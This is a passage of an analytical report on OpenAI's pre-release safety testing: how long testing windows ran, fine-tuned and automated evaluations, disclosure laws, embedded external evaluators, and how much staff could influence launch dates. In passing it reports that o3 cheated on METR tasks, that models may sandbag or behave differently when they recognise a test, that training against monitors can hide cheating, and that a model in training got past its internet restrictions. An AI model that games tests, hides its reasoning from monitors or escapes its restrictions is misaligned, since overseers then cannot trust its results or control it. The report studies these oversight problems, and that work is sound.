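OpenAI has a better defence in its system cards for o3-mini and o3, where it wrote that it had tried custom training when relevant. For o3, this included a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Such a version is useful because a test of a model that refuses to answer mostly measures its refusals. But removing a model's refusals lets testers see the skills it already has, while training it on a dangerous task may give it new ones. When OpenAI discussed o3's biological results, it mentioned launch candidates and helpful-only versions, but not a copy trained specially for biological threats.

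By the time o3 came out, version 2 of the framework had weakened the promise. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall that the company had updated the document. His charge is therefore strongest for o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released while the beta still applied. For o3, OpenAI was arguably within its newly rewritten rules.

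The August 2025 study of gpt-oss showed that OpenAI could run a serious fine-tuned evaluation on a new model and let outsiders criticise the method. It doesn't show that OpenAI had done the same for o1, o3-mini or o3. OpenAI had a special reason to test gpt-oss this way, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. The test may matter less for closed models such as o3, whose users never receive the weights, but it is still useful. Somebody could steal the weights, and a fine-tuned copy gives testers a rough idea of what users might later get from the model with better prompts and tools.

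OpenAI could settle the matter by stating which models it fine-tuned for which dangerous tasks. Until it does, the public evidence supports Adler's cautious claim that follow-through was limited, but does not prove that OpenAI ran no such tests on newer models.

### Does automation make a short window adequate?

OpenAI defended its shorter tests by saying that automation had made them more efficient, and this argument has considerable merit. Developers can run automated tests on every version of a model, so they can spot a sudden jump in ability early. Automated tests also make it easier to compare one model with the next, and they can save experts' time. For example, OpenAI used another model to grade o3's long answers about biological threats, after checking that its grades agreed with those of a biosecurity expert. It could then grade thousands of answers without asking the expert to read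 each one.

OpenAI also never claimed that automated tests were enough without periodic deep dives.

Automated scores can be too high or too low. A score may be too high because the model looked up the answers online, which is why OpenAI left browsing out of some of its results for o3. A model can also inflate its score by gaming the scoring, and METR needed people to sort the real cases of this from the false alarms. A score may be too low because testers never found the right prompt or tool.

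An underestimate matters more the closer a model is to a threshold. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional-level hacking exercises with ten attempts at each, and o3 solved 59% with twelve. The two sets of exercises may not be the same, but the increase is far too large for two extra attempts to explain. In biology, OpenAI already considered its models close to the High threshold. A slight underestimate would have done no harm for GPT-4o but could have changed the decision about o3.

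In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems for which those limitations would no longer be enough. If so, OpenAI was cutting testing time just as precise tests were becoming more important.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR's experiments on o3 show how hard this is to exclude. METR told o3 that its task would help scientists do research with real-world consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. This is worrying if o3 believed the story, but METR expected the examples to look obviously contrived to the model, so it could not rule out that o3 would act differently if it thought the stakes were real. Repeating the same test would measure the cheating rate more precisely but would not resolve this uncertainty.

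OpenAI's framework treats sandbagging as a subject for research. If testers suspect it, they are supposed to find a test that overcomes it or assume that the model can do more than it showed. Making that assumption takes no extra time, but it may force OpenAI to add safeguards that the model doesn't need, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer the slower option of finding a better test.

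Automation may eventually speed up this work as well. In a trial with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to look for cheating in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious results and 10 random ones to read. The classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. In 2026, OpenAI added measurements to o3's system card suggesting that automated monitors judge a model's behaviour much better when they can read its reasoning than when they see only its actions. OpenAI also found that o3 had little control over how it wrote that reasoning, which is mildly reassuring because it would make it harder for the model to hide things there.

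These methods could let a small team check far more runs in a week. o3's outside testers did not have them as a routine tool before launch, and METR warned that as models improve, people may become less able to confirm what a monitor flags. Training a model to avoid setting off a monitor may also teach it to cheat less visibly, so a clean result would need more checking.

Later events are also evidence against relying on short automated tests alone. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily suspended an internal model whose behaviour its pre-release evaluations had missed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*. By November, OpenAI said that its demands for stronger evidence were slowing its releases.

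Automation is a good reason to shorten testing when a model closely resembles its predecessor and is far below every threshold, but a poor one when the model is close to a threshold or the main worry is deception. In November 2026, Apollo planned to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, partly to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

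## Did later models get more testing time, and does any rule require it?

In July 2024, when the Washington Post reported on GPT-4o's test week, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had committed to allowing more testing time in future. The preparedness team's anonymous representative, who had said "Let's not do it again", told the newspaper that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the article.

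Neither of them gave a number of days, so the promise is hard to check. It most naturally means that the preparedness team would get more than a week with the final version of each later model, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how long the team had for any of them. The best evidence concerns external evaluators, who work towards the same launch dates but may get a model earlier or later than OpenAI's own staff. If OpenAI gave its staff a month and METR a week, it would have kept its promise, but we could not tell that from METR's dates.

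### Documented testing windows

Most of the dates come from METR, which has tested many OpenAI models and sometimes reports when it got access. It tested GPT-4o only after the launch, so any access to later models before release was an improvement. METR had o1-mini, a small reasoning model, from 28 August to 9 September 2024, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, from 3 to 9 September. OpenAI released both on 12 September, nine days after METR first got o1-preview and about two months after OpenAI's promise.

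METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week before its release in February 2025, and its work on o3 that spring spanned 15 days. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies about the longest continuous access any external evaluator had before release. For o3, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" from a list that also offered "more than three" and "more than five", which fits METR's 15 days.

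OpenAI's answer also suggests either that nobody used the early access it offered in December 2024 for the full 17 weeks, or that OpenAI did not count those researchers as external evaluators, since the survey was about organisations that OpenAI had commissioned. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks for its own model but declined to name its evaluators.

The most detailed timeline comes from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

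METR described this as a two-week evaluation, and it had some version of the model for 15 days before release. But METR collected everything in the report after the bug warning, except the results it labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. The warning came two days before the preliminary report and a week before the release. METR still used the earlier days to study why the early checkpoint failed some tasks and to try it on two long programming projects.

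OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested early checkpoints of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, but it gives no dates. METR (2026) listed what it received to test GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, but did not say how long it had to test it. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has no entry for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, or for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

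| Model and release | What the figure counts | Length | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | METR's access before release | None | OpenAI's system card |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR's access | 12 days, starting 15 days before release | METR's report on o1-preview |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR's access | 6 days, starting 9 days before release | METR's report on o1-preview |
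| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint | A week before release | METR's report |
| o3, April 2025 | METR's work on earlier checkpoints | 15 days | OpenAI's system card |
| o3, April 2025 | Longest continuous access of any external evaluator | More than two weeks, but not more than three | OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Outside review of OpenAI's methods, without separate tests | "Multi-week" | OpenAI's account of external testing |
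| GPT-5, August 2025 | Outside organisations' tests of early checkpoints | No length given | OpenAI's account of external testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR's access, from the first checkpoint to release | 15 days, or 12 for the final checkpoint | METR's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's access to the final checkpoint | No length given | METR's report |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | METR's access before release | No report listed | METR's list of reports |

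### Is there a trend?

METR had 15 days between first access and release for o1-mini, nine for o1-preview, seven for GPT-4.5 and 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It worked on o3 for 15 days. METR had more time with each of these models than with GPT-4o, but the whole increase came in September 2024. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was released in November 2025, METR had no more time than it had with o1-mini.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed public reports and found longer time frames in some recent evaluations, including work by METR and OpenAI, but wrote that external evaluators continued to get days rather than weeks. External testing has also been short at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, where Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

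The rows in the table measure testing time differently, so small differences between them mean little. Some give the dates of access and others the length of the work. The window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, could be 15 days, 12 days or one week, depending on whether it is counted from the first checkpoint, the final checkpoint or the bug warning. The models also differ in how much testing they need. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a small step beyond GPT-5, so two weeks was probably more adequate for it than for a model far more capable than its predecessor.

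It can also be unclear which version of a model a safety result describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used the general names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers could use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An outsider could not tell from the card which dated version had produced the scores. The number of days spent on testing is less informative when readers don't know which version was tested.

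Evaluators may also have got more done in two weeks in 2025 or 2026 than in two weeks in 2024, because they had better access. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also completed a checklist about the model, which made METR more confident in its results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

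Such assurances save time because testers do not have to search for problems they can rule out by asking. They also make the evaluation less independent. METR wrote that it had not verified OpenAI's answers and had assumed they were true.

At the same time, the models became harder to measure. METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. With more testing time, it could have read the suspicious runs more carefully. But it also needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, and people have to design those long before a model arrives for testing.

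METR's reports on OpenAI models stop after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so they give no dated testing periods for the most capable models, for which the length of testing matters most. This gap doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped giving METR access. METR notes that system cards discuss its work further, and by 2026 it was also assessing the risks of whole companies and their internal systems.

Confidentiality probably contributes to the gap. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of an evaluator's agreement are confidential, and OpenAI must approve publications in writing. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had the final say over the content of system cards. However, METR said it had changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, and its detailed dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show that OpenAI can permit such disclosure.

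OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what good evaluation reports should contain, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods and the resources available. "Resources" could include time, but the document does not mention it explicitly. Adding the date on which evaluators received each checkpoint would take almost no effort and would reveal little of commercial value after a launch.

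### Releases without a system card

Some releases had no system card at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, on 14 April 2025, two days before o3. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of current abilities.

This argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk, because if OpenAI had already tested more capable models and found them acceptable, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold. But a less capable model can still behave badly in new ways, such as being more willing to follow harmful instructions, and outsiders had no system card to check for such faults. The decision also relied on OpenAI's own view of which models were at the frontier.

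OpenAI gave a different reason for o3-pro, which it released in June 2025. The model was the same as o3 but used more computing power on each answer, so OpenAI referred readers to o3's card. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover the whole system, not only the model inside it. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so.

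OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 two months later strengthens this objection. GPT-5 also had a "pro" setting with more computing power, and in most areas OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for the pro setting's. It tested the pro setting separately in biology because the model was near the High threshold there and the extra computing power could raise its scores.

The same reasoning seems to apply to o3-pro, since OpenAI already considered its models close to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. A missing card shows that OpenAI did not report the results, which is a less serious charge than releasing an untested model. But without a card, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI ran the tests.

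In other cases OpenAI published the system card after the launch. GPT-4o's came out 87 days later. OpenAI opened deep research to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February, as it prepared to widen access. The staged release gave OpenAI more time to test, but the first users relied on tests that nobody outside the company could read about.

### What do laws and pledges require?

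Companies promised internal and external testing before release in the 2023 White House commitments, which Held cited to defend the GPT-4o tests. The commitments set no minimum length for testing, so a week could satisfy them. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

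The European Union comes closest to regulating testing time. Companies can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to finish their work. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what that involves.

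The paper's own classification of testing times runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Twenty business days is four calendar weeks, about twice METR's longest dated window with OpenAI, but the figure describes one end of a range of practices. A company accused of giving too little time could cite its competitors' short windows as evidence of current best practice, so a standard based on best practice may preserve the industry's habits.

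American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets no minimum testing time, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, they must also publish a report summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

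However, the California law makes a company's own promises more important, because a developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty. If OpenAI wrote "at least three weeks" into its framework, California could enforce it. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as the document the law requires, but that framework sets no length for the tests, so the state has no promised length to enforce.

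SB 53 would also make it harder to release a model without a system card. It applies to models above a threshold of training compute, so OpenAI could no longer exempt a model above it simply by saying the model was not at the frontier. It is less clear whether a "pro" setting counts as a substantial modification, since the underlying model does not change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and does not appear to set a minimum testing time. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes provisions that require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

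An annual audit could expose a developer that ran shorter tests than it promised. But OpenAI releases several models a year, so the auditor might not examine a rushed test until months after the launch. And if the developer never promised a particular length, the auditor would have no commitment on length to check.

California has also sued OpenAI. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The complaint draws on about 80 incidents in which, Bonta says, OpenAI lost control of its systems. A court might examine the company's launch schedules, but the accusation ITPro reported is more about loss of control and culture than about how long testers had.

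### Should there be a minimum testing period?

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who questioned the company's use of fine-tuned evaluations, has proposed requiring companies to allow a minimum period for testing before they release a frontier model.

The best argument for a mandatory waiting period is that it would reduce the competitive pressure to cut testing short. A company that tests for an extra month while its rivals do not may lose customers and publicity, as the reported reason for GPT-4o's launch date illustrates. If every company had to wait, safety staff would no longer need to persuade leaders to accept that disadvantage. Companies would also gain little by rushing their testers, because finishing early would not bring the launch forward.

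More time would improve the tests as well. Charnock and colleagues wrote in their January paper that it lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, find errors in them and run them again. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example, since the warning about a bug came a week before release and would have been much less damaging with a month left.

It is harder to decide when the clock should start. Suppose that a rule had required 20 business days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ignoring public holidays:

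| Event that starts the clock | Date | Earliest release | Delay from the actual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR gets the first checkpoint | 4 November | 2 December | 13 days |
| METR gets the final checkpoint | 7 November | 5 December | 16 days |
| OpenAI warns of the bug | 12 November | 10 December | 21 days |

If a minimum testing period began with the first checkpoint, a company could hand over an unfinished model early and keep changing it, so the rule would not guarantee any time with the version the public receives. If every change restarted the period, developers would have a reason not to fix faults that testers found late. A workable rule would probably have to restart the period for changes that raise a model's abilities but not for safety repairs, and someone would have to judge which kind each change was.

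Another objection is that longer evaluations take up employees' time and can interfere with release schedules, as Charnock and colleagues noted. For a minor update with little new ability, the harm to users from a month's delay could outweigh the safety benefit. Evaluators also have limited staff. If several companies had to give METR four weeks at once, METR might not have enough people to do much testing before the waiting periods ended.

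Charnock and colleagues partly answer this with their levels of access, which range from the lightest for minor updates to the deepest for models with a large jump in ability. Testing time could follow the same scale. Companies would then have an incentive to describe large improvements as small ones, so each model's category would have to be set by an outside body or by an automated comparison with the previous model.

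The objection that has gained the most force since 2025 is that release comes too late to be the main safety check. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that use. A minimum testing period before release might even lengthen the time a company uses a model that outsiders have not cleared.

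This is a good argument for testing earlier, but there is still a case for a minimum period. Some dangers, including the biological and cyber misuse that the Preparedness Framework covers, arise mainly when millions of people get a model, so the days before release still matter. A modest minimum for models with a large jump in ability, combined with checks during development, seems more defensible than the same fixed period for every release.

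### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies' newest commitments mostly address the earlier stage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues.

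METR had already tried the idea. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic used to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and even on site they had too much material to analyse themselves in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

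Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a route for serious concerns to reach the board. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They think the risk of evaluators learning trade secrets can be managed through vetting, supervision and limits on what they can take away. They concede that the work could slow or displace other activities at both organisations.

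On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture's role is more open to question. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but equity is only one source of influence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

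OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their planned work lasts longer than METR's usual fortnight, at least where a length is public:

| Organisation | Planned work at OpenAI | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six |
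| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of its monitoring | Not stated |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated |

The Apollo figures come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Transluce figure from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It is less certain that the work has started. OpenAI said the assessments were beginning, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relayed a TechCrunch report that Apollo had not said when its pilot would start.

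thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that they fall short of what Altman promised. The terms support him. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An ordinary researcher at OpenAI presumably does not work under such limits.

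The evaluators also have protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The anonymous testers of 2024 and 2025 were in a worse position because they could describe a rushed test only by talking to reporters.

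OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which several companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can investigate. An evaluator whose access ended early might be able to complain publicly but would have no obvious legal right to more time.

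The first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may catch a deceptive model months before launch, which a two-week test of a final checkpoint could not do. They are not designed to replace the biological and cyber tests that OpenAI's staff run before release.

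## How much could safety staff influence the launch date?

No law or company rule guaranteed OpenAI's testers a minimum number of days, so staff who wanted more time had to persuade the people who set the launch date. They could push for a later date, a different version of the model, a launch without some of its features, or a better process for the next model, but getting one of these did not guarantee the others.

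### Moving the date

Safety staff seem to have secured launch delays before GPT-4o. The source who told Kahn and colleagues that Murati refused to allow more time in May 2024 also said she had delayed some earlier launches for safety teams, over commercial teams' objections.

The source had no obvious reason to invent a precedent that flatters the company, although the precedent does make the later refusal look worse. Fortune did not say which models Murati delayed or for how long, so its description would fit a two-day delay to a minor product as well as a two-month delay to a flagship model.

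If the source is right, staff got extra time because one senior executive, Murati, took their side. The beta framework gave them a formal route through the Safety Advisory Group, but the source described teams pleading with Murati. That informal arrangement works only while the executive agrees with staff, has enough authority over the launch date and stays at the company.

Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Altman told staff that he would oversee the technical teams himself for the time being. Anyone who would once have asked Murati for an extra week of testing now had to convince Altman without her support.

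Google's conference may explain why Murati's answer was different in May. If OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google, a week's delay would have defeated that purpose. Her earlier delays may have been easier to grant because no rival's event was close.

### The dispute over o1

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 as a less capable preview and a "mini" version for mathematics and coding. One source told Kahn and colleagues that some employees considered the model too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many teams under Murati believed that it was not ready and that nobody had really shaped it into a product. The source said the company overruled them.

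Altman reportedly wanted to release o1 almost as soon as it finished training, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. At the time, the company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. A funding round has its own timetable, but OpenAI had more control over it than over the date of Google's conference.

The source also said that the post-training team, which makes a trained model's answers more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 after the launch, although it normally finishes this work beforehand. If the team had not completed its ordinary work, the pre-launch tests covered a model that OpenAI already meant to change. Refinement after a launch isn't dangerous in itself, since OpenAI keeps updating its models for as long as people use them.

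These objections concerned both quality and safety, and it is unclear how many were about safety. A team can oppose a launch because the product is unreliable without thinking that it could help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote publicly about "a fierce conflict" with Zoph during o1's development, but that conflict was over computing power, so it doesn't confirm a dispute about safety.

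OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about o1 with a statement from two members of the board's Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. Their opinion deserves some weight because they presumably saw test results that Fortune's source may not have.

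However, Kolter and Nakasone's statement, as Fortune printed it, did not address whether staff had asked for a delay. OpenAI did not announce the committee's power to delay a launch until 16 September, four days after o1 came out. As far as the public record shows, their committee therefore could not have stopped the release they were defending by itself.

### No known request over o3

For o3, there seems to be no comparable public account of safety staff asking for a later date, or of a leader granting or refusing one, though the Financial Times' sources complained that testers had too little time. Staff may have asked in private. They may also have concluded after GPT-4o and o1 that asking was pointless, which would suggest they had little influence but leave no record of it.

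By then, OpenAI had lost several people senior enough to make such a request. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, listed the departures of John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, in August 2024 and of Lilian Weng, the company's safety lead, that November. OpenAI's top official for catastrophic risks stepped down in April 2025, around the time of o3's release. Nothing links these departures to o3's schedule.

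### Choosing the version or holding back features

The fallback plan gave the preparedness team some influence over which version of GPT-4o would ship, if its representative's account is accurate. Leaders agreed to the plan in April, before anyone had found a problem, when agreeing required little of them. The final version passed, so OpenAI never had to use the plan. It is unknown whether leaders would have switched to the older model with two days to go.

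The o1 preview could have been a similar compromise, in which OpenAI kept the date but released less than the full model. Fortune did not report that safety staff had asked for this, and OpenAI may simply not have finished the full version.

There is better evidence about delays to individual features. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice mode at the May launch and planned to give it to a small group of paying subscribers in late June. It then said it needed another month, and that the full release would come towards the autumn. OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content" (9to5Google, 2024). It said it was also working on the user experience and on infrastructure that could serve millions of people in real time.

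The headline of The Star's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* (2024) mentions only safety, which was one of three reasons for the delay. OpenAI did not say which of them required the extra month. If its servers could not have handled the demand, voice mode would have been late regardless of what the safety teams thought.

Safety was probably a real reason for the delay, though. The last phase of outside red teaming used the voice mode and ran until late June, when the first subscribers were due to receive it. Without a delay, OpenAI would have had almost no time to fix any problems the testers found.

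The voice delay therefore shows that OpenAI would hold back part of a product it had already shown to the public. Nobody has reported who asked for the one-month delay, so it does not show that safety staff forced the decision. Delaying voice was also easier than moving the launch, because OpenAI had already received publicity before Google's conference and customers could use the rest of GPT-4o in the meantime.

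OpenAI imposed much stricter conditions on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defensive work. It warned other users that safety checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so once test results put Astra at that level, staff did not have to rely on a sympathetic executive to get these restrictions.

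### Changing the process for the next model

After GPT-4o, staff had some influence over OpenAI's stated plans. The company promised more testing time for later models, and the preparedness representative's remarks, reprinted in the Sun Journal, suggest that his team wanted this too.

It is harder to show that safety staff got the time. The dispute over o1 is discouraging because the model launched only two months after the Post reported the promise.

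OpenAI's reviews may have been improving from a low starting point. Former director Helen Toner said the methods of the company's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *Making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry," Toner says*, a short news item about Elon Musk's lawsuit. But she left OpenAI's board of directors in November 2023, about six months before GPT-4o's launch.

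The clearest gain in staff influence came in August 2026 and concerned training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors training and test runs in which a model can use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

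In May 2024, GPT-4o's launch would go ahead unless testers found something alarming. The new rule reverses that default by stopping a suspicious run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong.

An incident on 20 September 2026 suggests that staff could act more slowly than the rule requires. A research model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than the rule allows. The rule also gives them no say over launch dates.

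### What staff did when they lost

Jan Leike resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who also resigned that month, led Superalignment, which studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike did not lead the preparedness team, and the timing alone does not show that his resignation was connected to the test week.

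In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it then had to the Superalignment team's work. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen sources familiar with that work, reported that the team never received the resources it was due. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike's resignation is therefore better evidence that safety teams lost arguments about resources than that anyone refused to give testers more time.

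William Saunders had already left by then, so the pattern of rushed safety work that he described in a podcast interview concerns earlier products.

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to exempt workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a New York Times report that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees, who complained of "recklessness and secrecy".

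The letter's signatories wanted leverage through the freedom to tell outsiders when they thought their employer was moving too fast. They did not ask for longer tests. They had not fully obtained that freedom by October, when the people who spoke to Fortune about GPT-4o and o1 still insisted on anonymity because they feared breaking non-disclosure agreements.

Some employees went to reporters instead. They did so too late to change GPT-4o's launch date, but the coverage revealed that testing had taken a week and put OpenAI's promise of more testing time on the record, so others could hold the company to it.

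On 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. They asked, among other things, whether the company would honour its promise of computing power for safety research, stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, and let government agencies test its next major model before release.

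Altman responded publicly at the start of August. He said that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, that it had cancelled the terms against criticism, and that it was arranging early access for the US AI Safety Institute. The computing promise had become easier to keep because it now covered the whole company's safety work rather than one research team's. The early access led to the institute testing o3 before its release. But none of the three measures guaranteed testers a minimum number of days.

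Many other safety researchers left. A former researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had left by August 2024. Over roughly the same period, according to Kahn and colleagues, the company grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800, with many of the new staff in sales, product management and other commercial jobs.

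Resignations can hurt a company that needs rare skills, and threatening to resign may win concessions. But employees who have left can no longer argue for a delay in meetings. Some who stayed told Fortune they hoped for less internal conflict now that colleagues they saw as too worried about safety and reluctant to release anything were leaving. If that attitude was common, the resignations made later requests for more testing time less likely to succeed.

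### When OpenAI did wait

OpenAI has delayed a whole model and given safety tests as the reason. In March 2025, Altman announced plans for the open-weight (downloadable) model that became gpt-oss. According to ActuIA, he attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough. In July, about a week before the new date, he delayed the model again, this time citing safety tests.

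This time Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long it would take. He explained in the post, reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated the delay as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep up with Chinese open models, so waiting put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

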